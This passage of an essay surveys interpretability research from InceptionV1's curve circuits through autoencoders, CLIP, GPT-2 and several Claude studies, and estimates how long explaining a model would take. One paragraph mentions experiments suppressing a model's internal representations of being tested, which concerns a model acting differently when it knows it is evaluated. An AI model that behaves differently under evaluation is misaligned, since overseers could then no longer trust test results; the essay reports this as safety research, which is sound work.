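and averages the result over the pictures. A neuron with activation 10 scores only 1 if the next neuron barely reacts to it (a slope of 0.1), while one with activation 3 and a slope of 2 scores 6. The program then picks a fixed number of neurons $k$ in each layer, those with the highest total scores to the neurons it has picked in the neighbouring layers, and sweeps back and forth until its choices stop changing.

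The team gave it 100 photographs of cabs, minivans, pickups and sports cars, 25 of each, and set $k$ to 5 for mixed4b, mixed4c and mixed4d, so it picked 15 neurons in total. These included all four neurons of the circuit in *Zoom In*: 4b:373, 4b:237, 4b:491 and 4c:447. The team reports that the other 11 also respond selectively to cars, so the Distill group's diagram was correct but incomplete.

The extra neurons in mixed4d are the most interesting, because Olah and colleagues had described how the network spreads its car feature over dog neurons in that layer. Apparently the layer also has some neurons that mainly detect cars. The two findings are compatible, since the program chose neurons by their activity on car photographs, which can't show how many dog neurons also carry a little information about cars.

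To test whether the circuit matters, the team replaced the activations along its paths with those from a picture of a banana and measured how much the network's output on sports cars changed. The output changed more than it did with circuits chosen at random, by weight size, or by their effect on the final scores.

They ran a more controlled test on a modified network. They made composite pictures, each showing two objects from a set of ten ImageNet classes side by side on a plain background, and fine-tuned InceptionV1 on 60,000 of them to recognise 20 such pairs, for example "tabby and pajama". Since each pair consisted of two known objects, they knew which intermediate concepts the network ought to represent. They then ran the program on 25 pictures of each concept and disabled the neurons the program found. Accuracy fell sharply on pairs containing that concept and rose slightly on the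 rest. With the sports car circuit disabled, the network's predictions for a picture of a sports car and a loafer were spread about equally among all the pairs that include a loafer. Disabling the same number of neurons, chosen for having the largest weights, had almost no effect.

That last comparison is somewhat unfair to the Distill group, which looked closely at what each neuron detects as well as at which weights were large. Rajaram and colleagues also acknowledge that their method requires every layer of a circuit to have the same number of neurons. The method automates the search for neurons, but a person still has to work out what each of the 15 car neurons detects and why the weights between them make sense. The search may be a small part of the work for curves and a large part for dogs and cars.

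### Autoencoders on the later layers

Gorton's 2024 paper stops at mixed3b, as the Distill catalogue does. In *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*, Bozoukov (2025) trained autoencoders on the next five layers, mixed4a to mixed4e. These layers contain 2,896 neurons, half of the model's total.

Ordinary sparse autoencoders often have many dead features, which almost never activate. Bozoukov therefore used a version that has no sparsity penalty and keeps only the 32 strongest features at each position. Each autoencoder had 16 times as many features as its layer had neurons and was trained on about a billion lists of activations. To keep most of these from coming from backgrounds, Bozoukov used only the ten positions in each photograph with the largest activations.

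The aim was to find out whether related features are concentrated in the same branch, as the Distill group had found for curves. In mixed4b to mixed4e, the features in the 5×5 branch mostly concern animals. In mixed4b, they often respond to animals in a certain pose or part of the picture, and in mixed4d and mixed4e, they often respond to particular kinds of dog. The 5×5 branch of mixed4a seems to specialise in complex shapes, and the 1×1 branch of mixed4d seems to specialise in colours.

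Bozoukov also traced one circuit. Features in mixed4b for left-facing and right-facing animals both feed an animal feature in mixed4c, which feeds features in mixed4d for fluffy white fur and dogs' legs. The first step resembles the dog-head circuit in *Zoom In*. To find the connections, Bozoukov removed a feature's typical activations in one layer, saw which activations changed most in the next, and looked up the feature that matched them best. This shows that features in one layer influence features in the next, but doesn't explain how the weights produce that influence.

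The evidence that these features belong to one branch is also weaker than it looks. According to Bozoukov, about 40% of the norm, or length, of the animal feature in mixed4c lies in the 5×5 branch, which has 64 of the layer's 512 neurons. A random direction would typically have 12.5% of its squared length in that branch, but 35% of its length, because $\sqrt{0.125}\approx 0.35$. The feature is therefore strongly concentrated in the branch if the 40% refers to squared length, but barely more than chance would make it if the 40% refers to plain length.

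At 16 features per neuron, the five autoencoders have about 46,000 features in total. Bozoukov describes a small selection of them and says it is not a full taxonomy. Bozoukov also mentions a 2024 blog post in which Gorton trained an autoencoder on mixed5b, the last layer before the final scores, and found interpretable features there and a circuit leading from mixed5a. Gorton called that work a preliminary exploration.

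### One continuous curve feature

In the most recent work on the model, *Structuring Sparsity* (2026), Fel, Jacobs and colleagues return to curves and change the description again, arguing that many features are not single directions. Their team, mostly at the interpretability company Goodfire, includes Nick Cammarata, who had labelled the curve patches by hand for Distill.

The block-sparse featurizer resembles a sparse autoencoder whose directions are grouped into small blocks. Only a few blocks can be active at once, but each direction within an active block can take any value, positive or negative. A block can therefore represent a feature that varies continuously, such as the orientation of a curve.

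A little trigonometry shows why this suits curves. Suppose a layer represents a curve at angle $\theta$ by two numbers, $\cos\theta$ and $\sin\theta$. A neuron that multiplies them by $\cos\varphi$ and $\sin\varphi$ and adds the results gets

$$
\cos\theta\cos\varphi+\sin\theta\sin\varphi=\cos(\theta-\varphi),
$$

which is largest when the curve is at angle $\varphi$. Ten choices of $\varphi$ give ten curve detectors, and an autoencoder with a longer list can add more in between. On this view, the ten neurons and Gorton's additional features are all samples of the same continuous feature. Fel and colleagues report exactly this for InceptionV1, using generated pictures of curves at different angles.

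They also found that, besides a part that goes through one cycle as the curve turns a full circle, the block has parts that go through two or more cycles, which nobody had described before. These are called harmonics. The table gives the first two, and their sum, for a curve at various distances from a detector's preferred angle.

| Distance from preferred angle | First harmonic | Second harmonic | Sum |
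|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 45° | 0.71 | 0 | 0.71 |
| 90° | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| 180° | −1 | 1 | 0 |

At 45 degrees from the peak, the first harmonic still has 71% of its maximum value, but the sum of the first and second harmonics has only 35%. A neuron that reads both can therefore be more selective than one that reads only the first. A neuron that reads only the second responds equally to a curve and to the same curve rotated 180 degrees. Fel, Kowal and Byun, in *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers*, use this to explain the 2020 observation that some families of curve neurons repeat every 180 degrees instead of every 360.

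The method's results depend partly on its assumptions, because it looks for blocks and will always return them. In tests on artificial data with known shapes, it recovered 93% to 97% of the variation in each shape, compared with about 53% for a standard autoencoder. But the researchers built those data on the assumption that features are low-dimensional shapes, so the test favours their method. The explanation of the 180-degree families is better evidence, because the researchers had not set out to explain those families.

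If they are right, the hand-set network in *Curve Circuits* still shows how weights can produce curve detectors, and the drawn curves still show what the neurons respond to. But the list of features has changed. It had ten entries for curves in mixed3b in 2020, more in 2024, and arguably one by June 2026, 11.7 years after the model's release.

### What is still unexplained

Twelve years after the paper on InceptionV1, published knowledge of its neurons still thins out quickly after the early layers:

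| Layers | Neurons | What researchers have published beyond pictures |
|---|---|---|
| conv2d0 to mixed3b | 1,056 | A catalogue of all neurons, detailed studies of two families, and examples of autoencoder features |
| mixed4a to mixed4e | 2,896 | Circuits for dog heads and cars, and examples of autoencoder features |
| mixed5a and mixed5b | 1,856 | A preliminary study of autoencoder features, with one circuit |

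The last two rows cover 4,752 neurons, or 82% of those in the model. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) catalogued the first five layers in *An Overview of Early Vision in InceptionV1* and asked to what extent later features would allow a similar taxonomy. Nobody appears to have published such a taxonomy for the later layers, either for the neurons or for the features that autoencoders have since extracted.

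Autoencoders have produced purer features, but there are many more of them to examine. At one minute each, Bozoukov's 46,000 features would take about 770 hours, compared with about 97 hours for the 5,808 neurons of the whole model. Bozoukov therefore proposes automated labelling and an online display of all the features at once as the next steps. A program could do a first pass of describing the features in far less time, but its labels would need checking, because Net Dissect had probably mislabelled many neurons in mixed3b.

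Labels would not explain the weights. The curve detectors still seem to be the only part of InceptionV1 that anyone has rebuilt by hand. No one seems to have published an account of how the network recognises even one of its 1,000 classes, from pixels to final score.

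## How soon later models were studied, and how much of them was explained

In March 2021, while the Circuits thread was still running, most of the same researchers published a study of a new vision model that had been announced two months earlier. Later studies of language models came out between 11 weeks and nearly four years after the models' releases. All these lags run from a model's public release to a study's publication. They are shorter than the 5.5 to 6.4 years for InceptionV1. But the studies explain quite different things, so the lags alone are a poor measure of progress.

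### CLIP: new neurons, old tools

CLIP is a model that matches images with text. According to OpenAI's *CLIP*, it was trained to predict which of 32,768 text snippets originally accompanied an image. To classify a photograph, a user writes a description for each class, such as "a photo of a dog", and picks the one CLIP rates as the best match. CLIP was as accurate on ImageNet as the original ResNet-50, without training on any of ImageNet's labelled photographs.

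OpenAI's *Model Card* dates CLIP to January 2021. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) described many of its neurons on 4 March. Seven of the eight authors had worked on the Circuits thread, and the eighth, Alec Radford, had developed CLIP. He was the first to notice that CLIP was learning to read, and he advised the project every week. The team therefore almost certainly started before CLIP was announced, and the work took longer than the two-month gap suggests.

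They already had most of the tools. The Decoder notes that they examined CLIP with Microscope, which OpenAI had released in April 2020. Goh also developed a way to search for neurons using text, and a version of feature visualisation that shows different aspects of a neuron separately. The neuron the team made famous, which responds to Spider-Man, is in the final layer of a convolutional version of CLIP, according to Bau Lab's *Neuron Interpretation*. The convolutional architecture may be partly why the old methods still worked, since existing feature visualisation had failed on vision transformers, the type of model used in OpenAI's best-performing version of CLIP.

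The Spider-Man neuron responds to photographs and drawings of the character, and to the written word "spider". Fortune (2021) describes another that responds to the colour yellow and to the words "banana" and "lemon". Goh told the magazine that the findings might show neural networks are "not as incomprehensible as we might think". The team also found neurons for famous people, regions, emotions, religions and holidays. Cammarata labelled more than 1,500 images to check what some of these neurons respond to, nearly twice as many as for the curve detector.

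If CLIP's neurons respond to a written word as they do to a picture of what it names, adding text to a photograph should change its classification. The team wrote "iPod" on a piece of paper and taped it to an apple, and CLIP classified the apple as an iPod with near certainty. In the Alignment Newsletter, Rohin Shah warned against concluding that CLIP had mistaken the apple for an iPod, because it could give only one label to a picture that contained both an apple and the word. He later wrote that better-worded descriptions greatly reduce such errors.

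Shah also pointed out that CLIP can often identify a photograph as taken in San Francisco, but the team couldn't find a San Francisco neuron, or any sign that the model combines "California" with "city". The knowledge may be spread over many neurons, as the car feature is in InceptionV1. The study mostly describes what neurons respond to rather than explaining how CLIP's weights produce those responses, so these neurons count as "named" in the terms used for InceptionV1's coverage.

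### What changes in a language model

The remaining models are transformers trained to predict the next word of a text. A transformer divides the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and keeps a list of numbers for each token, called the residual stream. Each layer reads these lists and adds its own results to them. Within a layer, attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens, and a block of neurons called an MLP then processes each token's list separately. After the last layer, the model converts the last token's list into a score for every token in its vocabulary. It picks one of the likely tokens, adds it to the text and repeats. Training adjusts the weights so that the token that comes next in the training text gets a high score.

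Transformers are harder to study neuron by neuron than InceptionV1. In the talk *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, Olah said that they have a lot more superposition than vision models. Every layer also adds to the same residual stream, so a neuron can affect neurons many layers later, and there are implicit weights between distant layers as well as neighbouring ones. Attention heads have no counterpart in InceptionV1. One type, the induction head, searches for an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts that whatever followed it will follow again.

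### GPT-2 small: one task and 26 attention heads

OpenAI released GPT-2 small, a language model with about 124 million parameters, in February 2019. Wang, Variengien, Conmy and colleagues published *Interpretability in the Wild* 3.7 years later, on 1 November 2022. It explains how the model completes sentences such as "When Anna and Tom arrived, Tom gave a book to". The right answer is "Anna", the indirect object, so the task is called indirect object identification.

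They found that the model solves it in three steps:

1. Some attention heads detect that one name, "Tom", has occurred twice.
2. Others use this to stop later heads from attending to "Tom".
3. The later heads attend to the remaining name, "Anna", and copy it to the output.

The full circuit contains 26 of the model's 144 attention heads (18%), divided into seven groups. Some of these 26 are induction heads. Most of the 26 matter at only one or two positions in the sentence, so the circuit includes 1.1% of all pairs of a head and a position.

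To test this account, the team switched off every head outside the circuit by replacing its output with an average. They then measured how much higher the model scored the right name than the wrong one. If this difference is $D_{\text{full}}$ for the whole model and $D_{\text{circuit}}$ for the circuit alone, the result was

$$
\frac{D_{\text{circuit}}}{D_{\text{full}}}\approx 0.87.
$$

The Distill group never published a figure like this for InceptionV1, so the GPT-2 study went further in this respect. But the 87% applies only to sentences the team generated from a few templates. They also left all of the model's MLPs running, so some of the 87% may depend on computation they hadn't explained. Their stricter tests, such as checking whether the circuit contained every head that matters, also showed gaps in the explanation.

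Wang and colleagues, who did not work for OpenAI, chose the old model GPT-2 small because it was small and anyone could download it. The 3.7-year lag therefore does not measure how hard the model was to understand. As with InceptionV1, much of that lag was probably time when nobody was attempting this kind of explanation.

### Claude 3 Sonnet: millions of features

Anthropic released Claude 3 Sonnet on 4 March 2024. Eleven weeks later, on 21 May, its researchers Templeton, Conerly and colleagues published *Scaling Monosemanticity*. The paper used sparse autoencoders to extract features from the residual stream at a layer about halfway through the model.

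Their largest autoencoder had about 34 million features, but roughly 65% of them were dead, leaving around 12 million. On average, fewer than 300 were active on any one token. One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in English text, in text in other languages and in pictures. When the researchers forced this feature to a very high value, the model began to write that it was the bridge, so the feature influences the model's output.

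The autoencoders' reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variance in that layer's activations. This is a generous measure of how much was explained, since it counts features that nobody has looked at. As an example of what was missing, the team noted that Claude could list all of London's boroughs, but they had found features for only about 60% of them. They thought finding all the model's features with the same method would take far more computation than training the model had.

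The study most resembles the catalogue of InceptionV1's early layers. It describes what features respond to and barely covers how the model computes them. The catalogue classified every neuron in five layers, but no person could read through the study's 12 million features. At one minute each, that would take 200,000 hours, or about 100 working years.

### Claude 3.5 Haiku: tracing one prompt at a time

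Knowing a model's features doesn't explain how it gets from a question to an answer. In March 2025, Anthropic researchers addressed this with attribution graphs, which show the features active on one prompt and how much each contributed to the others. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) compares such a graph to an execution trace, which records what a program computed on a single run and from which inputs.

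To draw one, the researchers first train a network, similar to a sparse autoencoder, that reproduces what the model's MLPs compute, using features in place of neurons. For a given prompt, they hold the attention patterns fixed so that one feature's effect on another is simple to calculate. If a feature has activation 3 and its connection to a later feature has weight 2, it contributes 6 to the later feature. They then remove the features that contribute little to the answer, and a person groups and labels the rest.

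*On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, by Lindsey, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, applied this method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. Anthropic had released the model in early November 2024, a little under five months before the paper came out. In one example, the model had to name the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The graph showed features for Texas leading to features for Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with ones for California, the model answered "Sacramento", as we'd expect if it was using the state as an intermediate step.

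The researchers reported that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even a successful graph captured only a fraction of the model's computation on its prompt, so this figure isn't the share of the model they understood. Anthropic estimated that a person needed a few hours to make sense of one graph, for prompts of only tens of words. The researchers also chose which prompts to try. Satisfying insight into a quarter of a random sample of users' conversations, many of them far longer, would be a much stronger result.

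Because the attention patterns are fixed, the graph shows what information an attention head moved, but it also leaves out why the head attended to one token rather than another. For some tasks, this is the main thing that needs explaining.

### How Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break a line

Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues published the closest counterpart to the curve work on 21 October 2025, just under a year after the release of Claude 3.5 Haiku, the model they studied. Olah was one of the seven authors. They examined how the model continues text that has a fixed line width, as in old emails and some source code. Like curve detection, this is a narrow ability that nobody deliberately trained into the model, and researchers can easily make test cases for it.

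A person can see when a line is nearly full. A language model receives only a series of numbers that identify the tokens, with no indication of how many characters each contains. If the line width is $k$, the current line already has $c$ characters and the next word needs $n$, the model should start a new line when

$$
k-c<n.
$$

In the team's main example, $k$ is 50 and $c$ is 42, which leaves 8 characters. The next word, "aluminum", needs 10 with its space and full stop, so it doesn't fit. The model has to estimate $k$, $c$ and the length of the next word, and it can infer $k$ only from the earlier lines.

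The team wrapped ordinary prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line, the model predicted the line breaks well at every width.

#### Ten features for the position in a line

Gurnee and colleagues used a dictionary of 10 million features and found ten that track the number of characters so far in the line. Each fires over a range of counts that overlaps with the next. For example, one is active from about 35 to 55 characters and the next from about 45 to 65. The ranges get wider further along the line. The researchers compare these features to InceptionV1's curve detectors, which divide up the range of orientations in much the same way and also happen to number ten.

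They also found a simpler description. When they averaged the model's activations for each count from 1 to 150, the 150 averages lay along a smooth, twisting curve, and six dimensions captured 95% of the variation. The ten features are like markers along this curve. Fel and colleagues later described InceptionV1's curve detectors similarly, as samples of one continuous feature. Working with many separate features makes a fairly simple computation look complicated, and Gurnee and colleagues call the extra effort a "complexity tax".

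#### Counting characters and comparing them with the width

The model estimates the character count with several attention heads in its first two layers. After a line break, each head attends mostly to that break for a certain number of tokens, then spreads its attention over recent tokens, which roughly indicates how many tokens have passed. The head in effect multiplies by the average token length, about four characters, and corrects for tokens that are longer or shorter than usual. For example, ten tokens give an estimate of 40 characters, and a correction of 2 makes it 42. No single head is accurate over the whole range, but their combined output is. Five heads in the first layer account for 93% of the variation in the true count, and eleven across the first two layers for 97%.

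Other heads then compare the count with the line width. A simplified version uses only two dimensions. Suppose that the model represents each number as a direction on a circle, and that each extra character turns the direction by a small angle $\alpha$. If a head turns the count forward by $o$ characters before comparing it with the width, the match between the two is

$$
\cos\bigl(\alpha(k-c-o)\bigr),
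$$

which is largest when exactly $o$ characters remain. The head works for any line width because only the difference $k-c$ matters.

One such head isn't enough, because it can give the same match for a nearly full line and one with plenty of room. With $\alpha=2^\circ$ and $o=11$, the match is 0.98 when either 5 or 17 characters remain. A second head with $o=5$ gives 1.00 when 5 remain and 0.91 when 17 remain. The researchers found several heads like this in the real model, each with a different offset, and together they determine the remaining space much more precisely. The real curve also has more than two dimensions, which separates nearby counts more clearly than in this example.

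In later layers, the model combines the remaining space with the length of the word it is about to write. It represents the two in nearly perpendicular directions, so a straight boundary can separate the words that fit from those that don't. The team built such a boundary from average activations and tested it on real text. Given one place where the line should break and one where it shouldn't, the boundary ranked them correctly 91% of the time.

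#### How they tested the explanation

When the researchers deleted the directions that represent the count, the model got much worse at predicting line breaks but hardly any worse at predicting other tokens. They then replaced the count in the "aluminum" example with other values, changing only the six dimensions, and this changed whether the model predicted a line break.

They also used their account to find a new way to make the model fail. Some of the counting heads also attend to the characters "@@", which mark a position in a format programmers use to list changes to files. If those heads start counting from "@@", inserting it into ordinary prose should disrupt the count, and it did. The team then tried 180 different pairs of characters. Most reduced the probability of a line break only moderately. The few that had a large effect were mostly pairs used in code, and they also tended to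 divert the heads' attention.

I find this the most convincing part of the study, because "@@" was a prediction about behaviour the team had not yet seen.

#### Comparison with the curve detectors

Gurnee and colleagues traced how the model handles line breaks, from the input tokens to the output, and measured what happened when they interfered with that process. Their explanation covers more of the path from input to output than *Curve Circuits*, which stops at an early layer.

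In other ways, the curve work went further. Olah set a network's weights by hand to reproduce curve detection, but nobody has done the same in a transformer for Claude's line-breaking. The line-breaking team also didn't work out how the model combines several earlier lines into one estimate of the width, or how it handles uncertainty in its count, documents whose line width changes, and words made of several tokens. To explain how the model predicts the next word itself, they relied on labelled features and gave no detailed mechanism.

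They also found the mechanism in much the same way as in the earlier work. They first tried to do without the dictionary of features and made little progress, partly because they didn't know which quantities to look for. The features helped them work out what to look for, but they couldn't tell dozens of similar features apart from examples of text that activated each one. They could distinguish them only by using artificially wrapped text, much as the earlier work had used drawn curves to settle questions that couldn't be settled with photographs.

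The ten counting features are one millionth of the dictionary, which itself captures only part of what the model represents. Even if we add the features for line width, remaining space and line breaks, the share is much smaller than the curve detectors' 0.17% of InceptionV1's neurons. However, the first is a share of features and the second is a share of neurons, and we can't calculate a share of the model's parameters because Anthropic hasn't published its size.

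### Claude Sonnet 4.5: words the model could say

Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 29 September 2025. On 6 July 2026, a little over nine months later, Gurnee and others at the company published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They reproduced the key results on two related models, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

The study asks which of the model's internal representations it can put into words. The researchers measured how a small change to the residual stream at one layer affects the final layer, at the same token and at later ones. They averaged this over a thousand prompts, which gives one table of numbers per layer:

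$$
J_\ell=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right],\qquad t'\ge t.
$$

Here $h_{\ell,t}$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and token $t$. The Jacobian lens multiplies an activation by $J_\ell$ and then applies the model's usual final step, which gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. The highest-scoring tokens are the words that this activation tends to make the model output, now or later. The researchers use "J-space" for the part of the activations that a few of these word directions can describe, usually no more than 25 at a time.

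Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes a test in which researchers asked the model to think of a sport and then name it. The lens showed "Soccer" just before the model answered "Soccer". When the researchers replaced the soccer direction with the rugby direction, the model answered "Rugby". They also asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has. Replacing "spider" with "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6, although the question named neither animal.

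#### A small share of the activity

The J-space never accounted for more than 10% of the variance in a layer's activations, but this figure doesn't measure how much the J-space matters to the model's computation. When the team split concepts into a part inside the J-space and a part outside it, the inside part had only 6 to 7% of the variance. Yet swapping the inside part put the new concept among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the outside part.

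However, most of what the model does doesn't depend on the J-space. Anthropic says that after researchers removed the J-space's most active contents throughout the text, the model still wrote fluently and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before. But its performance on multi-step reasoning tasks fell to nearly zero.

The lens doesn't show most of the line-breaking mechanism. Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026) point out in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* that the number of characters in a line stays out of the J-space unless the task explicitly requires it. When the researchers asked the model to count silently, "forty" appeared in the lens at the end of a 40-character line. Two of the most detailed studies of Claude models therefore describe largely separate kinds of processing.

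#### What the lens leaves out

The lens can name only concepts that have a single token in the vocabulary, so "prompt injection" appears as two separate words. It doesn't show how concepts relate to each other. Its output is noisy in roughly the first third of the model's layers, and even in later layers the lens sometimes produces word lists that the researchers couldn't interpret. They also didn't find out what causes a concept to enter the J-space.

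Dehaene and colleagues question how much independent content a list of 25 words represents, since several of the words may describe the same thing. After seeing a draft of this criticism, the researchers added analyses that suggested around six coherent ideas.

*Verbalizable Representations* is a broad study, and its tests of cause and effect are much stronger than those for most neurons in InceptionV1's catalogue. But reading a word from an activation is closer to naming a neuron than to explaining a circuit. We learn that "spider" was present and that the answer depended on it, but not how the weights turned a description of spinning webs into "spider".

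### Comparing the lags

The table lists the six studies by lag and by what each covers.

| Model and release | Study | Lag in years | Kind of coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, January 2021 | Goh and colleagues, March 2021 | 0.2 | Named neurons |
| GPT-2 small, February 2019 | Wang and colleagues, November 2022 | 3.7 | One ability, using 26 of 144 attention heads |
| Claude 3 Sonnet, March 2024 | Templeton and colleagues, May 2024 | 0.2 | Features from one layer, with at least 65% of its variance |
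| Claude 3.5 Haiku, November 2024 | Lindsey and colleagues, March 2025 | 0.4 | Partial circuits for about a quarter of the prompts tried |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku, November 2024 | Gurnee and colleagues, October 2025 | 1.0 | One ability, traced from input to output |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | *Verbalizable Representations*, July 2026 | 0.8 | Concepts with one-word names, with at most 10% of a layer's variance |

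The GPT-2 and line-breaking studies are the fairest comparison with *Curve Circuits*. Each of the three explains one narrow ability in terms of the components that compute it, and tests the explanation by changing the model or rebuilding part of it. The lag between a model's release and this kind of study fell from 6.4 years for InceptionV1 to 3.7 years for GPT-2 and 1.0 year for the model in the line-breaking study.

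The studies of CLIP and Claude 3 Sonnet belong with the InceptionV1 catalogue, which took 5.5 years, because all three mainly describe what neurons or features respond to. The July 2026 study fits this group less well because it describes the model's activity at a given moment and doesn't list the model's parts. The attribution graphs of March 2025 don't fit either group well. They cover many abilities, but each graph explains only one prompt.

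The percentages in the last column can't be ranked or added up, because they count different things (attention heads, prompts and variance) and none can be converted into a share of the model's behaviour. Even the two variance figures aren't comparable, because an autoencoder with millions of features will reconstruct far more of a layer than 25 words can, whether or not anyone understands the features.

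The starting point also differs between rows. Wang and colleagues were outsiders who could begin only once GPT-2 small was public. In every other row, the developer's own staff did the research and could work on the model before anyone else had access to it. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a safety report published on the day of release, included experiments in which researchers suppressed internal representations related to being tested. The lag to those first results was therefore zero. One example in Anthropic's summary of the July 2026 study also comes from its pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, although the company doesn't say whether it used the lens at that point.

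Outsiders still can't repeat these experiments on the Claude models, because Anthropic doesn't publish the weights. For the July 2026 study, Neel Nanda, who leads a language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, independently replicated some of the findings on a model with public weights.

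## What one precedent can show about language models

The history of InceptionV1 suggests a pessimistic argument about language models:

1. Researchers took about six years to explain parts of a small image classifier in detail.
2. Even then, they left most of it unexplained.
3. Language models are far larger.
4. Developers replace their leading language models within months.
5. Researchers will therefore understand a language model only after it has stopped mattering, if they understand it at all.

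This conclusion also depends on two assumptions that the list leaves out. The first is that work on one model saves little work on the next. The second is that people must understand most of a model before their understanding is useful, for example in deciding whether the model is safe to release. The fast replacement of models would matter much less if explanations carried over between them, and their size would matter less if answers to a few questions were enough.

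### How much of the six years was work

The six-year figure makes InceptionV1 look harder to explain than it was. For more than three of the 5.5 years between the model's paper and *Zoom In*, nobody on the team was trying to explain neurons from their weights. The work then took very roughly one to five person-years. Many more people work on interpretability now, and those starting out have the team's methods. In his introduction to an interview with Neel Nanda for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Robert Wiblin writes that the field grew from a handful of researchers to hundreds in five years. Explanations of single abilities also come out sooner now. The account of how Claude 3.5 Haiku breaks lines was published a year after the model.

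More people and better tools seem to have produced narrow results sooner, but hundreds of researchers haven't explained a whole large language model either. Wiblin also reports that Nanda considers the most ambitious vision for the field "probably dead".

The low coverage of InceptionV1 is also hard to interpret. About 82% of its neurons are still outside the catalogue, but the group began to split up in December 2020, when Olah left OpenAI, and he then moved on to language models. The catalogue may be unfinished because the work is difficult, because too few people were interested, or for both reasons. One way to separate these explanations is to estimate how much work it would take to finish.

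### The cost of finishing InceptionV1

Assume that naming a neuron takes five minutes, since the Distill group gave many neurons in its catalogue only a few minutes each. Assume also that a detailed study of a ten-neuron family takes one person three months, which is a guess at what the group meant by spending "months" on the curve detectors. With 2,000 hours in a working year, that comes to 50 hours per neuron. If $N$ neurons remain and each takes $t$ hours, the effort in person-years is

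$$
E=\frac{N\,t}{2{,}000}.
$$

Naming the 4,752 neurons outside the catalogue would take 396 hours, or about ten weeks for one person. Studying in detail the 5,783 neurons other than the curve and high-low frequency detectors would take about 145 person-years. A team of 30 could do that in five years, which is a lot of work but not an absurd amount for a model that people cared about.

For a language model, we have to count features instead of neurons. The largest autoencoder trained on Claude 3 Sonnet found about 12 million active features in one layer. Dario Amodei, a co-founder of Anthropic, writes in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts. The table applies the same two rates to both numbers.

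| What remains to be explained | Naming, at five minutes each | Detailed study, at three months per ten |
|---|---|---|
| InceptionV1 | 0.2 person-years | 145 person-years |
| 12 million features | 500 person-years | 300,000 person-years |
| One billion features | 42,000 person-years | 25 million person-years |

Studying a given number of units in detail takes 600 times as long as naming them. In a 2021 interview with 80,000 Hours, *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, Olah said that having 1,000 people systematically audit important models didn't seem "entirely crazy". At these rates, 1,000 people could name 12 million features in six months but would need 300 years to study them in detail.

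These rough estimates could be wrong in either direction. The slow rate is probably too high because the Distill group spent part of its time inventing methods that others can reuse. But the 12 million features come from a single layer, and naming or studying each one separately wouldn't explain how they work together.

Rotational symmetry simplified the curve circuit by a factor of 50, but the slow estimate's figure of three months for ten neurons already includes the saving from explaining ten rotated copies together. Symmetry could therefore shorten the estimate by at most another factor of five, and only if a language model's features repeat in some comparable way.

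Olah acknowledged to 80,000 Hours that the largest language models already had millions of times as many parameters as the curve circuit, but he was still optimistic, partly because he thought stronger models often have cleaner features. He cited work by Jacob Hilton in which features became more interpretable as the training data became more diverse. Later comparisons of vision networks did not show that more capable networks were more interpretable, so Olah's argument is a weak reason to expect each feature to take less effort to understand.

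### Which rate automation could change

Automation can already reduce the cost of naming. Amodei describes a method called autointerpretability, in which an AI system examines the features of a model and describes them in human terms. People would then need to check only a sample of the descriptions. If they check $n$ descriptions chosen at random and find a fraction $q$ to be wrong, the usual 95% margin of error is about

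$$
1.96\sqrt{\frac{q(1-q)}{n}}.
$$

With a sample of 1,000 descriptions, the margin of error is at most about three percentage points. Checking them at five minutes each would take 83 hours. Estimating how good the names are would therefore take people about as long for a model with a billion features as for one with 12 million.

However, checking a sample shows how common mistakes are, not which of the unchecked descriptions are wrong. If 5% of 12 million descriptions are wrong, 600,000 features have misleading names. The line-breaking study also found that some features look alike in ordinary text, so an automatic labeller that saw only such text would probably confuse them.

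Newer methods avoid labelling features one at a time. The Jacobian lens turns any activation into a list of words, but it misses most of the activity. NLAs use a second network (a "verbalizer") to explain activations in words. The essay *the pragmatic interpretability trap* objects that the verbalizer can make up the thoughts it is supposed to report, and that nobody can trace which part of an activation led to the explanation.

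Automating the detailed work has been harder. In 2025, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had found only a small number of circuits, manually, and expected a model to contain millions. If a person needs three hours to understand one attribution graph, a million graphs would take 1,500 person-years, far less than 300,000, but each graph explains only one prompt.

Programs can also find the neurons in a circuit, as the 2024 work on how InceptionV1 detects cars showed. But someone still has to explain why the weights between those neurons make sense, design tests that could prove the explanation wrong, and notice odd results. If AI systems learn to do this reliably, the work could go much faster. Published results on language models don't yet show that they can, and a developer would need some reason to trust one AI system's explanations of another.

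Olah seems to have become more hopeful about automation. In 2021 he called it a good fallback but not his favourite option, because it would combine several immature ideas and could fail in more ways. In a later talk, he listed it among his reasons for optimism about scale. By then, superposition worried him more than scale did. Automation can't label or connect features that nobody has separated. *Interpretability Dreams* (Olah, 2023) likewise describes superposition as the immediate problem and scaling as a longer-term one.

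### How quickly developers replace models

ResNet overtook InceptionV1 after about a year, but people could still download and study the older network long afterwards.

Anthropic's mid-sized models have changed faster. Claude 3 Sonnet came out in March 2024 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, with versions 3.5, 3.7 and 4 in between, so a new version appeared about every five months. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Sonnet in July 2025, about 16 months after its release. A study that takes a year could therefore describe a model that is two versions old and has a few months left in service.

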